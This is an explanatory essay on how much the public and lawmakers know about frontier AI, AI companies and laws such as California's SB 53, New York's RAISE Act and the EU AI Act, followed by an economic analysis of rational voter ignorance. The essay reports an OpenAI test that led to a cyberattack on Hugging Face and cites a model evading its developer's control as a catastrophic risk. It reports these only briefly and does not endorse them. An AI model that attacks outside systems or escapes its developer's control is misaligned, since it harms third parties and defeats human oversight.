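# How much the public and policymakers learn about AI risks, AI companies and AI policy

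## What is there to know about frontier AI, and what counts as knowing it?

Political scientists, survey researchers and AI governance scholars study how much voters, legislators and officials know about frontier AI systems (the most capable ones) and the companies that build them. Governments in the United States and Europe are writing rules for these systems, and most of the facts they need originate inside a few companies.

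A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. That definition is awkward for lawmakers, because the set of frontier models keeps changing and a company has to be able to work out in advance whether a rule covers it. California's statute uses computing power instead, defining a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, contains the full text. A foundation model is one that learns from a broad set of data and adapts to many kinds of task, like the models behind ChatGPT. The legal class doesn't quite match the everyday one, because a model above the threshold stays in it after better models appear, and a very capable model trained with unusually little computing power could fall outside it. The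 statute requires California's Department of Technology to reconsider the definitions every year from 2027.

A frontier developer, often called a lab, is a company that trains such models. The American developers mentioned most often are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. California imposes heavier duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year.

### Risks, conduct and policy

It helps to separate what frontier AI systems could do, what the companies have done and what the law requires, because a person can know a lot about one of these and nothing about another.

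Risks are the harmful things the systems could do, such as breaking into a computer network through a previously unknown software flaw. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists this among the dangers that were hypothetical until recently and now have documented cases. California law sets a far higher bar for a "catastrophic" risk. A model must materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also do one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

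Company conduct is what developers did, tested, hid or promised. In July 2026 an OpenAI test led to a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Senator Josh Hawley then sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions about the attack and the company's response (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Knowing about conduct in this case means knowing, for example, what OpenAI was testing and what it did once it found out about the attack.

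Policy here means what a law or bill requires. California's SB 53, for instance, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.

The Hugging Face attack bears on all of these, but knowing about one doesn't mean knowing about the others. A reader who followed the story for weeks might still not know whether California law required OpenAI to report the attack, and the news coverage would not settle it. The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized.

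Policy, company conduct and risk also differ in what makes an answer correct. Answers about policy can be checked against a text, and answers about conduct against records, though outsiders may be unable to see those records. Risk is harder, because much of what people want to know about it is a forecast, and experts disagree about the forecasts. A true-or-false question on whether AI will escape human control is therefore an opinion question. A fair test of knowledge about risk has to stick to what models have already done or what particular experts have claimed.

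### The main laws and proposals

Five policies recur in the American and European debate. In early December 2026 they stood as follows.

- California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and makes all frontier developers report critical safety incidents to the state. It has been in force since January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for a tougher regime on 18 November, including compulsory independent testing and a state power to order emergency shutdowns, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They are still recommendations.

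- New York's RAISE Act (the letters stand for Responsible AI Safety and Education) imposes similar duties with a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, as reported in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), and signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The state has opened its registration portal, but the law takes effect only on 1 January 2027, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains.

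- Federal preemption of state AI laws means a federal rule that blocks or overrides them. Congress has passed no such rule. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) traces the attempts: a ten-year moratorium on state laws that the Senate threw out by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, an executive order that December directing the Justice Department to challenge state laws, and the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026. One of the bill's two authors, Lori Trahan, is now reworking it so that it would displace only the less stringent state laws, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

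- The EU AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models, a broader class that takes in the frontier ones, to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. These duties have applied since August 2025 and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, as The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out. The ceiling is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

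- The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a single page that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies promise internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a committee of the board, all of it voluntary, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes. At a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

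Only SB 53 and the EU's rules bind developers today. New York's RAISE Act is already law and will bind them within weeks. The FRONTIER Act is still a proposal and may never become law, despite its name, because American bills carry the word "Act" in their titles from the day a member introduces them.

### Three ways of measuring knowledge

Awareness is whether people say they have heard of a subject. Perceived knowledge is how well they say they understand it, and tested knowledge is the share of factual questions about it that they answer correctly. Reports on public opinion often conflate these measures, even though they can differ widely.

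Suppose that Denise, who runs a pharmacy in Fresno, answers a survey in December 2026 about SB 53, California's AI safety law. She says she has heard a fair amount about the law and understands it "fairly well." The survey then asks her four factual questions. She knows that the law covers the biggest AI companies. But she thinks a developer needs the state's permission before releasing a model, when the law requires it to publish a report by the time of release. She also wrongly thinks that the state can order a dangerous model shut down, and that incident reports go to the attorney general rather than the Office of Emergency Services. Denise would count as informed on measures of awareness and perceived knowledge, even though she scores one out of four on tested knowledge.

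Her mistake about shutdowns is understandable, since she had read about the governor's recommendations in November and mistook them for the law. She has never heard of the RAISE Act and says she understands it "not at all". But when she reads in the survey that it is New York's AI safety law and is asked whether companies must report serious incidents, she reasons that such a law would probably require that, and answers correctly.

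Tested knowledge is the strictest of these measures, but it is useful only if the questions cover facts that could change someone's opinion. Few voters would change their minds about SB 53 on learning which state office receives the reports it requires. Knowing whether the White House accord is binding matters more, because a person who mistakes it for a law may conclude that Congress has nothing left to do.

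Correct answers also go out of date. A respondent who said in October 2026 that the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own incident-reporting duties for AI developers was correct. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline under which more protective state laws would stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The respondent's answer still describes the bill as introduced but not the version she wants, so whoever marks the test has to specify the text and the date.

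### How surveys do the measuring

Pollsters measure awareness with questions like "How much have you heard or read about SB 53: a lot, a little, or nothing at all?" They measure perceived knowledge by asking people to rate how well they know a subject, say from "not at all well" to "very well". They test actual knowledge with questions that have right answers, usually multiple choice, but guessing inflates the scores. If 60% of people get a true-or-false question right, only 20% may know the answer, because half of the other 80% would get it right by guessing. Offering "don't know" as a choice reduces guessing, although cautious people who half know the answer will choose it too. People who take the survey online can also look up the answers.

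On the day he signed the accord, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A question that uses only one of these terms may miss people who know a policy by the other.

Who answers a poll matters just as much. For a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as postal addresses, so that everyone on it has a known chance of selection. For an opt-in sample, people volunteer, typically on websites that pay small rewards, and the pollster weights their answers so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age and education. Weighting cannot correct for a difference that the pollster didn't measure. Interest in technology could be one such difference in polls about AI, since people who take paid online surveys may well spend more time with AI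 tools than their neighbours do.

A poll's margin of error measures only the chance error from random sampling. For a share p among n people chosen by simple random sampling, the 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For a result of 50% among 1,000 respondents, the margin is 3.1 percentage points either way, and for the same result in a subgroup of 100, it is 9.8 points. Weighting usually widens the margin. Opt-in samples aren't random, so any margin a pollster reports for one assumes that the weighting corrected for who opted in.

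Some people tell pollsters they have heard of things they haven't. To estimate how many, pollsters include a made-up item, such as a "Hartwell AI Standards Act". Suppose 12% say they have heard of it, and 20% say they have heard of the RAISE Act. If 12% of the people who have never heard of the RAISE Act also say they have, true awareness is (20 − 12)/(100 − 12), or about 9%, and more than half of the yeses are false. The correction is rough, because some invented names sound more plausible than others. It can change the finding altogether for obscure laws, but it makes little difference for a subject nearly everyone has heard of, such as AI itself.

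### How information travels from a company to a voter

Most facts about company conduct, and many about risk, begin as internal records such as test results, logs and messages between staff. Developers publish some of this information. The most detailed public document is usually the system card, in which a developer reports the tests and known risks of a model it releases. California requires developers to publish certain documents but lets them black out trade secrets and security details. Other information goes only to the state, in filings exempt from the public-records law.

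Outside evaluators can learn more if a developer gives them access. California enacted two laws in September 2026 to register AI auditors and give some of them official credentials, but neither requires developers to commission an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes.

Journalists work from published documents and from what people pass to them. LaCasse's round-up of a few weeks in Congress shows how much is passed to them. Axios had obtained Hawley's letter to Altman, Punchbowl News had seen an email from OpenAI to congressional offices, and Semafor had learned of Senate talks on a safety bill from unnamed sources. Officials have channels that the public lacks. For example, Senator Bernie Sanders planned a closed briefing for fellow lawmakers with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and a researcher who had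 helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Voters come last. They depend mainly on the news, and also on what campaigns and advocacy groups choose to tell them.

Information about frontier AI can be held up at any point before it reaches the public, sometimes by the government. In August 2026 the White House outlined to a few companies a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models before release, but did not publish the details. More than two dozen advocates from left and right wrote to demand them, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act. That September, a voter could not have found out what the process involved, however hard she tried. She would have scored the same on a survey as someone who had never opened SB 53, which is free online, but it makes sense to ask only the second person why they hadn't looked up the answer.

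## When is it worth a voter's while to learn about AI policy?

SB 53 is free to read, but reading it takes an evening, and working out how it differs from New York's law or the White House accord takes several more. The economist Anthony Downs's 1957 book *An Economic Theory of Democracy* is the usual starting point for the idea of rational ignorance, which means not learning about politics because the expected benefit to oneself doesn't justify the time and effort. OpenStax's *Voter participation and costs of elections* quotes his view that, for a great many citizens, rational behaviour probably "excludes any investment whatever in political information per se".

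### The voter's inequality

Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, an article that preceded the book, started from a rule that applies to any decision: gather another piece of information only if it is worth more than it costs. The cost is mostly time, and the worth is the improvement in the decision. Downs made the argument in words, but for a voter it fits on one line:

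learn if p × q × B + d > c

- p is the chance that her vote decides the election.
- q is how much the learning raises her chance of choosing the better candidate.
- B is what it is worth to her, in dollars, if the better candidate wins.
- d is what the knowledge is worth to her apart from the vote.
- c is the cost of learning.

The first three terms multiply because reading improves the outcome only if it leads the voter to a better choice and that vote decides the election.

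There is a good estimate of p. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) used state polls from the week before the 2008 presidential election. For each state, it multiplied the chance that the winner would need that state by the chance that, if the winner did need it, its vote would be tied. It estimated that the average American voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election.

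Denise, the Fresno pharmacist, values her free time at $20 an hour, so ten hours of reading about AI policy cost her $200. Before reading, she has a 50% chance of picking the presidential candidate who is better on AI. Afterwards she has a 70% chance, so q is 0.2. We assume for now that her vote has that average 1 in 60 million chance, and that the better candidate's AI policy would be worth $10,000 to her, which is generous. The expected benefit of the reading is then 0.2 × $10,000 ÷ 60 million, or about a three-hundredth of a cent. To justify the $200 through her vote alone, the better candidate's AI policy would have to be worth $60 billion to her.

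No plausible change to the numbers would close that gap. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, where a vote was most likely to decide the 2008 presidential election, p was about 1 in 10 million, which makes the benefit a fiftieth of a cent. The benefit is larger in smaller elections. Mulligan and Hunter (2003), in *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote*, found that one in every 89,000 votes for Congress and one in every 15,000 for state legislatures went to a candidate who tied or won by a single vote. With the same q and B, ten hours of reading would be worth 2 cents in a congressional election and 13 cents in a state legislative one. Even these figures are too high, because one legislator rarely decides alone whether a law passes, so the choice of legislator can't be worth $10,000 to Denise.

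Downs accepted that voters pick up some "free" information without looking for it, through the car radio or small talk with colleagues. His argument covers only what they would have to go out of their way to learn. A voter can also rely on someone else's judgement by following a cue, such as an endorsement from a group she trusts.

Downs agreed that the country would be worse off if everyone reasoned like this. If most voters knew which policies served them, governments would have to follow those policies or lose office, and everyone in the majority would benefit. But each of them would benefit whether or not she had read anything herself, so each leaves the work to the others. Governments solve the same problem in national defence by taxing everyone. Downs saw no equivalent for knowledge, because nobody can easily measure how well informed a citizen is or say how much she ought to know.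 He thought compulsory civics lessons were about as far as a democracy would go.

Surveys of general political knowledge fit his account reasonably well. Caplan's *Economists Versus the Public on Economic Policy* and its companion encyclopedia entries reproduce figures published in 1996. About 94% of American adults knew that a president's term is four years, which people tend to learn without trying. Only 52% knew that each state has two senators, and 30% knew that House members serve two-year terms.

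### Voters who care about other people

Denise's $10,000 is a purely selfish stake, and many people vote with the whole country in mind. Gelman (2024), in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, restates the point of a 2007 paper he wrote with Aaron Edlin and Noah Kaplan: a rational voter needn't be a selfish one. If she gives some weight w to the welfare of each of N other people, and the better candidate is worth b dollars to each of them on average, the inequality becomes:

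learn if p × q × w × N × b + d > c

Denise still gets her own share of the benefit, but it is too small to matter. Suppose that $100 is at stake for each of about 330 million Americans, and that she values a dollar to a stranger as much as ten cents to herself. Then w × N × b is $3.3 billion, and multiplying by p and q reduces it to $11. That is hundreds of thousands of times the selfish figure, but well below the $200 cost of the reading. She breaks even at about $1,800 per person. At $10,000 per person, the reading is worth $1,100, so she should do it.

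The break-even point depends heavily on where the voter lives. The table's bottom row uses an invented figure for a state that one party is nearly certain to win.

| Voter | Chance of deciding the election | Value of ten hours' reading at $100 a head | Break-even stake per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-placed states in 2008 | 1 in 10 million | $66 | about $300 |
| US average in 2008 | 1 in 60 million | $11 | about $1,800 |
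| Safe state | 1 in 1 billion | 66 cents | about $30,000 |

The size of the country makes little difference to this calculation, because in a larger electorate each vote is less likely to be decisive but the winner's policies affect more people. The philosopher Toby Ord has turned this into a lower limit on p, which Gelman's post discusses. If forecasts of the vote share have a single peak, p is at least about twice the underdog's chance of winning, divided by the number of voters. Suppose 12 million Californians vote for governor and the underdog has a one in ten chance of winning. Then p is at least 1 in 60 million, the same as in the presidential example. This matters to Denise because California's presidential vote is extremely unlikely to be tied, while her governor can sign or veto AI laws that bind companies whose models the whole country uses.

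Some people put p at figures like one in 10^90, so low that no stake could make up for it. Such a number can come from assuming that each voter chooses independently, with a known probability. If each of 100 million voters has exactly a 51% chance of backing the leader, a tie is almost impossible. But nobody knows before an election that the figure is 51% and not 50%, and that uncertainty makes a tie conceivable.

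The stake b is an expected value, so a small chance of an enormous loss can be enough to make learning worthwhile. Suppose a voter values a life at $10 million, close to the figure US agencies use when they weigh safety rules. She thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone, and that the better candidate would reduce it to 4.95%. The expected stake is then $5,000 per person, which makes ten hours of reading worth $550. Her neighbour thinks the chance is one in a million. Even if the better candidate would remove the danger, his expected stake is $10 per person and the reading is worth $1.10. Given his estimate, he can be right to spend the ten hours on something else, even if he is as public-spirited as she is.

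The same reasoning applies to voters who are hopeful about AI. Someone who expects AI to make the average American $10,000 richer, and who worries that regulation will prevent it, has $1,100 worth of reason to study the bills. So the voters who read about AI policy for the country's sake should come disproportionately from those who think the stakes are enormous, whether they are hopeful or afraid. These voters may still be wrong about the stakes, because someone who badly overestimates the danger has as much reason to read as someone who judges it correctly. And a voter who has never heard the case for catastrophic risk has no reason to look for it.

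I'm least sure of the weight of 0.1.

A weight of 0.1 implies that Denise would give up ten cents so that a stranger could gain a dollar, and that her concern for each stranger doesn't fade as their number grows into the hundreds of millions. Few people care about strangers in that way. With a weight of 0.001, the break-even stake rises to about $180,000 per person, and the reading would be worthwhile only if she believed that something like a catastrophe was at stake. Gelman defends multiplying the probability by the stake because people treat one in a million and one in a billion as zero, though the two lead to very different decisions when the stake is in the billions. He doesn't think people vote because of such calculations. He argues that voting can be reasonable for someone who cares about others when the stakes are high and the race is close, and the same applies to reading up beforehand.

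### What people learn about AI for themselves

Most of what people learn about AI has nothing to do with elections, and here the same calculation favors learning. Suppose Denise is choosing between two AI systems for checking prescriptions, and the better one would save her pharmacy $10,000. Ten hours of reading would again raise her chance of choosing correctly by 20 percentage points. The choice is hers alone, so p is 1 and the reading is worth $2,000, ten times what it costs. But she would learn about error rates and subscription fees, not about who has to report a critical safety incident.

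All such private benefits belong in d, but some lead people to learn much more about policy than others. A few people need to know about policy for their jobs. A lawyer who advises AI companies reads SB 53 closely because clients pay her to, which makes her a well-informed voter with no extra effort. Most employees learn for work which tasks a chatbot does well and whether it threatens their job.

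Investors have more reason to follow legislation. Someone who owns $50,000 in AI shares and expects a federal preemption law to raise their value by 2% stands to gain $1,000 if the bill passes, however she votes. But she only needs to know whether it will pass, and she can follow that closely without forming a view on whether it should. Even then, she may not earn anything from what she learns, since share prices probably already reflect what newspapers have reported.

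Parents want to know whether a chatbot is safe for a thirteen-year-old, or whether an accounting degree will still be worth having. Looking into the first question can teach them about child safety laws, but probably not about the duties of frontier developers.

Some voters also learn about AI because it interests them, which Downs listed first among the reasons why a rational person might be well informed. AI is an unusually interesting subject. A story about AI agents breaking into another company's computers is more exciting than a 15-day reporting deadline, so people who read for pleasure can be expected to know more about risks and company conduct than about the law. Some people also feel that they ought to keep up, or like to have an opinion to offer in conversation. They seldom need to know the details of a law for that, because the people they talk to rarely check.

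Private learning can therefore raise perceived knowledge without much improving tested knowledge of policy. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day may sincerely say she understands AI "very well" without knowing whether the White House accord is binding.

Relying too much on d is risky, because a term that covers every private motive can explain any amount of learning after the fact. The term is more useful when paired with the prediction that what people know about AI will follow what they use it for. If voters in closely fought states knew far more about AI bills than similar voters elsewhere, that would count against this prediction and in favour of p.

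### Why people vote anyway

Millions of people vote, although Downs's argument seems to imply that they shouldn't, because a vote worth a fraction of a cent isn't worth a trip to the polling station. The political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook gave the standard reply in 1968, which *Projecting Confidence* (2021) summarizes. They added a term D for the satisfaction of voting or the sense of civic duty, so that a person votes if P × B + D > C, where C is the time, effort and money it takes to vote.

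Voters' own accounts of why they vote give this some support. In YouGov's *Does your vote count*, political scientists describe asking people in two Boston suburbs on election day why they had voted. Two-thirds first mentioned something other than the result, such as habit, duty or the right to complain afterwards.

Duty explains turnout better than it explains learning. Voting is brief and other people can see it, but they don't find out whether a voter read the bills first. She can feel she has done her duty by turning up, and so vote in every election while knowing almost nothing about AI policy. Some people think the duty includes being informed, and for them d is larger.

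Voters also greatly overestimate p, the chance that their vote decides the election. When YouGov asked Americans for the chance that their vote would determine the winner of the 2012 presidential election, the median answer was 1 in 1,000. In *Beliefs and Voting Decisions*, Duffy and Tavits (2006) found that many participants in laboratory elections kept overestimating their chance of being decisive even after seeing how rarely it happened.

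This matters less than one might expect. If Denise believed that her chance of being decisive was 1 in 1,000, ten hours of reading would be worth $2 to her if she counted only her own benefit, still only a hundredth of the cost. If she counted everyone's benefit, at $100 a head, it would be worth $660,000, enough to justify closing the pharmacy to study AI policy full time. Hardly anyone behaves like this, so most people who give such answers can't be multiplying them by the stakes. YouGov's respondents were more likely to vote the lower they thought their chance of being decisive.

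Experiments disagree on whether people are more likely to vote when they believe an election is close. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020) showed voters polls that suggested either a close race or a lopsided one. The voters revised their beliefs, but their turnout didn't change, and a much larger trial in 2014 also found little relationship between perceived closeness and turnout. The researchers caution that the strength of this evidence depends on assumptions about how far the polls shifted beliefs. Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024) found the opposite in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*, and Duffy and Tavits's participants also voted more often when they thought their vote was more likely to be decisive.

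These studies measured turnout, not learning, so they bear on Downs's conclusion only indirectly. His conclusion may hold even if voters don't calculate whether learning is worthwhile. Someone who buys the wrong prescription software suffers the consequences and finds out within weeks, but someone who votes for the wrong candidate on AI gets the same government she would have had anyway and probably never learns of her mistake. That alone would leave people with little habit of studying before they vote, whatever they believe about the odds that their vote will decide the election.

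### Errors that people enjoy

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, thinks Downs's account is too generous to voters. He argues that if voters were merely ignorant, they would be unsure of their views and their mistakes would vary randomly, but on politics people are often both ignorant and certain, and they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Rational Ignorance versus Rational Irrationality*, Caplan (2001) proposes that people like holding irrational beliefs and do so more when being wrong does them little harm.

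Caplan gives the example of a trade policy that leaves every voter $1,000 worse off, though believing in it gives each of them comfort worth $10. The belief costs a voter $1,000 only if her vote is decisive, so she is better off keeping it as long as the chance of that is below 1%, which makes her expected loss less than $10. If everyone does this, everyone ends up $990 worse off. A surgeon might enjoy believing that he operates just as well drunk, but acting on that belief would soon harm his career, so he stays sober at work and holds comforting false beliefs only when he votes.

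People enjoy holding some beliefs about AI. A translator may like to think that the technology is all hype, and an enthusiast that the dangers are science fiction. Others may enjoy being among the few who see disaster coming. In the inequality, the pleasure a person would lose by finding out the truth also counts against learning, and it can keep her from reading even when the reading is free.

The difference between Downs and Caplan affects how much harm ignorance does. Suppose a million people vote. 900,000 of them toss a coin, and the other 100,000 are well informed and prefer one candidate by 51% to 49%. The coin-tossers' votes nearly cancel out, and the informed voters' favourite wins about 98 times in 100. Now suppose a shared mistake makes the 900,000 lean 52% to 48% towards the other candidate. The informed voters' favourite would then need more than 68% of their votes to win. If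 voters' errors about AI policy are random, a small informed minority may be enough to decide an election, but it probably isn't if the errors lean one way.

Caplan's critics accept that voters' errors lean one way but dispute the reason. Jeffrey Friedman, replying to him in Cato Unbound's *The Answer May Be Libertarianism* (2006), argued that Caplan's data show ignorance rather than irrationality, and that elites may suffer from it too. *The Irrelevance of Economic Theory to Understanding Economic Ignorance* makes a similar case and adds that there is no evidence that voters knowingly choose their mistakes. This criticism also applies to Downs. Denise had never heard of the RAISE Act, so she never decided that it wasn't worth her time.

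On AI policy, the critics seem to be right, at least about facts that people can look up. Denise's mistakes about release permits and shutdowns both make SB 53 seem stronger than it is, so they won't cancel out if many voters share them. But comfort isn't why she believes them, and anyone who read the same news could have made the mistake about shutdowns. Caplan's account is more plausible for beliefs about whether AI will turn out well, which people have stronger feelings about. It is also harder to test for those beliefs, because he identifies the public's errors by comparing its answers with those of economists, and AI experts disagree among themselves.

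Paying people for correct answers would help to tell the explanations apart. A few dollars should persuade someone to give up a belief that they hold for comfort and partly know is wrong. But no payment will get a correct answer from people who have never come across the facts, unless they have time to look them up.

### When the candidates agree

All of this assumes that one candidate is better on AI. If two candidates would do the same things, B is zero and studying their positions can't improve anyone's vote. Downs wrote that the incentive to become informed practically disappears when parties closely resemble each other. The Senate, for example, voted almost unanimously against the moratorium on state AI laws, so a voter who looked up the roll call would have found nothing to distinguish her senator from almost any other. For a loyal partisan, q falls to zero instead, because she would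 vote for her party whatever she learned about its AI policy.

Voters can't know whether the candidates agree on AI policy until they look, which is a reason to look briefly and to stop if the first half-hour turns up no difference. Candidates who vote the same way on one bill may still disagree about the next. For example, a senator can oppose a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but support a federal law that overrides the states in some other way. Voters who always back one party may also have a real choice in its primary.

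Voters can also use what they know to persuade other voters and to lobby the government, both of which Downs lists among the reasons to be informed. Persuasion adds little for an ordinary citizen. If Denise persuaded fifty friends to vote for the better candidate, the selfish value of her reading would rise from a three-hundredth of a cent to about a sixth of a cent. Lobbying can work even when the candidates are identical, because it targets whoever wins, but it suits organized groups better than an individual like Denise.

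The candidates may agree partly because voters know little about AI policy. A candidate gains little by working out a distinctive position on incident reporting if hardly anyone will notice it. When candidates offer no choice on the subject, voters have no reason to study it, which in turn leaves candidates with little reason to offer one.

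## Why do small groups with high stakes know more, and does it give them power?

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often get their way against much larger ones. Suppose a clause in an AI bill would save five companies $20 million each and cost 200 million adults $1 each, so the public loses twice what the companies gain. Following the bill and lobbying for the clause costs $1 million. Any one of the companies would pay that by itself, because it would still gain $19 million. A member of the public wouldn't spend an hour to save a dollar, and she would keep the dollar anyway if other people stopped the clause. Economists call the companies' interest concentrated and the public's diffuse.

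Olson argued that large groups can organise, but that they usually need something besides the common goal to keep their members. A union can make membership a condition of the job, and a farmers' association can sell its members cheap insurance. Once such an organisation exists, it can pay people to read proposed laws.

Olson's theory doesn't easily explain groups that form around a cause. Members of an environmental group may gain almost nothing for themselves when it succeeds, so by his reasoning they should leave the work to others. They seem more like the public-spirited voter from the previous section. A small, well-informed group can therefore form around a shared belief as well as around money.

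### Politicians please the people who are watching

Lohmann (1998), in *An Information Rationale for the Power of Special Interests*, explained how knowledge could give a group more influence than its numbers would suggest, even when every vote counts equally.

Her argument starts with an incumbent who wants to be re-elected. Voters want to keep able incumbents and remove poor ones, but they can't observe ability directly, so they judge it by what they can see of the incumbent's policies. People who monitor the incumbent closely can tell when a policy has helped or hurt them, and they vote accordingly. People who monitor poorly can't distinguish a harmful policy from bad luck, so their votes hardly depend on what the incumbent does. The incumbent therefore wins more votes by pleasing those who monitor closely. Small groups monitor more because, as Olson argued, it is harder to leave a job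 to others when there are few others.

A wasteful policy can win votes this way. Suppose two groups are the same size, but one perceives 80% of what a senator does to it and the other only 10%. She takes $30 from each member of the inattentive group and gives $10 to each member of the attentive one. The inattentive voters perceive a loss of $3 each, and the attentive voters perceive a gain of $8 each. She ends up more popular, although $20 of every $30 she took was wasted.

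It is less clear whether voters are worse off overall. Lohmann points out that above-average incumbents are more likely to survive scrutiny, and that better incumbents benefit everyone, including people who never looked at their records.

Almost everyone belongs to some attentive group. Denise has never heard of the RAISE Act, but if California cut what it pays pharmacies for filling prescriptions, she would see it in her accounts within weeks. *Representative Government and Special Interest Politics* describes each citizen as having a precise idea of the favours she receives and only a vague idea of their price. The vast majority would be better off if governments granted no such favours, but each person watches her own far more closely than the ones she pays for.

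Lohmann's explanation depends on voters judging incumbents by their past record, and on monitoring being a chore that group members would rather leave to each other. When people follow a subject for pleasure, or one rich donor pays for the monitoring, a large group can monitor as well as a small one.

### How a voter divides her attention

Matějka and Tabellini (2021), in *Electoral Competition with Rationally Inattentive Voters*, modeled voters' attention as a choice. They used the theory of rational inattention, in which people divide limited attention among subjects according to how much is at stake in each and how much effort it takes to follow.

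In their model, two candidates announce policies before an election. Voters can predict roughly what each will propose but not the details. A candidate might promise a certain property tax, for example, and then add exemptions during the campaign. Each voter decides how closely to follow each candidate on each policy. Her attention is a number between 0 and 1, the share of her uncertainty that she removes, and each further step towards certainty costs more than the last. Her best choice is:

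attention = 1 − k ÷ (u² × s²), or a small minimum if that is larger

- u is her stake, meaning how much a small change in the policy would matter to her.
- s² is how uncertain she is about the policy beforehand, measured as a variance.
- k is the cost of attention.

The minimum stands for what she learns without trying, like the news that Downs's voters heard on the car radio.

Because the formula squares the stake, modest differences in stakes produce large differences in attention. If k is 0.5 and s² is 1, a voter with a stake of 2 removes 87.5% of her uncertainty, one with a stake of 1 removes half, and one with a stake of 0.7 makes no effort and knows only what she hears on the radio.

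Entertainment lowers the cost k, so people can know trivial things better than important ones. Matějka and Tabellini cite surveys from the presidential race between George Bush and Bill Clinton, in which 85% of respondents knew that Bush had a dog named Millie but only 15% knew that both candidates supported the death penalty.

The formula leaves out the chance of deciding the election, which made reading so hard to justify in the previous section. Matějka and Tabellini assume that people read as if their own vote would decide, because they feel a duty to vote well or want to tell others that they did. The model therefore explains which subjects people read about if they already want to cast a good vote, but doesn't solve Downs's problem of why they would read at all.

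### Welfare weighted by attention

If a candidate changes a policy slightly, a voter with attention of 0.9 perceives nine-tenths of the change on average, and a voter with attention of 0.1 perceives a tenth. Candidates who want to win therefore act as if they were maximising the welfare of all voters, with each group's welfare multiplied by its attention. In this model, ignorance distorts policy only when some voters are more attentive than others. If all voters are equally attentive, even at a very low level, the weights make no difference and both candidates choose the policy that is best for voters in total.

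The result depends on the strong assumptions that candidates care only about winning and that they keep their promises. It also assumes that every group contains people who might vote either way, and that a benefit twice as large wins over twice as many of them. Finally, it assumes that voters' expectations are already fairly accurate, so they have only a little left to learn.

A worked example shows how much unequal attention can matter. Suppose an AI safety rule would cost 2% of voters $100 each and benefit the other 98% by $5 each. The average voter gains 0.98 × $5 − 0.02 × $100, or $2.90, so the rule is worth having. For simplicity, assume each voter either notices the rule or doesn't. Ponzetto's lecture slides, *Political Economics* (2010), use the same simplification, with uninformed voters relying on what they expected the parties to propose.

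If 80% of the small group notice the rule and 2% of the large group do, the attention-weighted sum is:

0.02 × 0.98 × $5 − 0.80 × 0.02 × $100 = $0.10 − $1.60 = −$1.50

A candidate who supports the rule loses more votes than she gains, so the rule fails. In the table, the small group's attention stays at 80% while the large group's varies.

| Share of the large group that notices | Attention-weighted gain per voter | Result |
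|---|---|---|
| 2% | −$1.50 | Fails |
| 10% | −$1.11 | Fails |
| 33% | +$0.02 | Passes narrowly |
| 80% | +$2.32 | Passes |

The exact turning point is 1.60 ÷ 4.90, or 32.7%. The large group can be much less attentive than the small one and still win, because it has more at stake in total. But at 2% attention, the small group is 40 times as likely to notice, so it could block a rule whose total benefits were almost 40 times its costs. For the rule to pass, each member of the large group would have to gain about $82 instead of $5.

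Members of the small group are more likely to notice the rule, and in the model they are also more likely to change their vote because of it. Voters who notice the rule and lose by it make up 1.6% of the electorate, and those who notice it and gain make up 1.96%, so a majority of these voters would favour it. The rule still fails because the model assumes that a $100 loss changes someone's vote 20 times as often as a $5 gain does.

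### Extreme views, small groups and public goods

The example simply assumed who was attentive. In Matějka and Tabellini's model, attention follows from what voters want and what they expect to get.

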